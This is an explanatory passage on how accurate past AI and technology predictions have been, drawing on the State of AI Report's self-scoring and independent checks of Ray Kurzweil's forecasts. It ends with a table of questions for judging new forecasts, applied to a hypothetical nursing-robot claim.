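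The State of AI Report (2026), an annual industry survey, has the best running record. Each issue ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the report publicly marks them a year later. By its own count, 33 of the 69 predictions marked since 2018 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. That is a success rate of 48% if partial successes count for nothing and 57% if they count for half.

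The State of AI Report attributes its misses more to timing than to direction. In 2018 it predicted that, within a year, access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. That didn't happen, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Other misses picked the right trend but the wrong company. The failures of 2014–2016 look similar. Swarms and laundry robots are arriving later than predicted, the Putnam result came earlier than predicted, and Watson was the wrong machine for a job that language models later did better.

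Calling a prediction "right direction, wrong date" can also become an excuse, because a prediction with no date can hardly fail. The report's own standard is that a prediction counts as a forecast only if its timing can turn out to be wrong.

In an analysis of their predictions up to 2024, they scored highest on what companies would do (75%, with half credit) and lowest on geopolitics and investment (38% each). This seems to support the suspicion about politics, but the two weak subjects had only four predictions each, so one more success in place of a failure would have raised either score to 63%. They scored 67% on their six policy predictions.

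In all three of these scorings, people marked their own predictions, which can be very unreliable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil commissioned a count that credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108 for 2009. When Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers assess predictions from his 1999 book, 42% of the assessments were true or weakly true. Todd, the State of AI Report, and Lifland and Kokotajlo all published unflattering results, which makes their marks easier to believe.

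### Checks for reading a new forecast

Some of the suspected errors held up well enough to help a reader judge new predictions. Suppose a robotics company announces, "Within five years our robots will care for patients at night and end the shortage of nurses." A reader could ask the questions below about that claim, starting with those with the most evidence behind them.

| Question | Why ask it | Applied to the example |
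|---|---|---|
| Is this about ability, use or effect? | Claims about ability did better under both markings | Lifting a patient safely is an ability, hospitals buying robots is use, and the end of the shortage is an effect. Each needs its own date. |
| What event would show that it was wrong, and when? | About half the old claims are still open | "Care for patients" could mean bringing water. The company should name the tasks and the number of hospitals. |
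| What single advance would change many answers at once? | Language models upset dozens of separate estimates | A robot hand that handles cloth and skin well would bring forward washing, dressing and lifting together. |
| Who has to pay for it, and who can block it? | One state could veto a ban, and a war created the demand for drones | Hospitals, insurers and regulators all have to agree. |
| What did the demonstration leave out? | Swarms and Watson did well in tests and then stalled | A film of one robot in an empty ward shows nothing about cost, breakdowns or frightened patients. |
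| If a critic answers "not soon", until when and because of what? | Dreyfus was right about the old methods and wrong about later ones | "Not with today's hands" is a better objection than "not in our lifetime". |

Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters for conditional estimates, because a probability alone doesn't help anyone choose between actions. The company could give one date if regulators treat the robot as a medical device and another if they don't. A hospital manager could then watch for the regulators' decision, which will come long before the five years are up.
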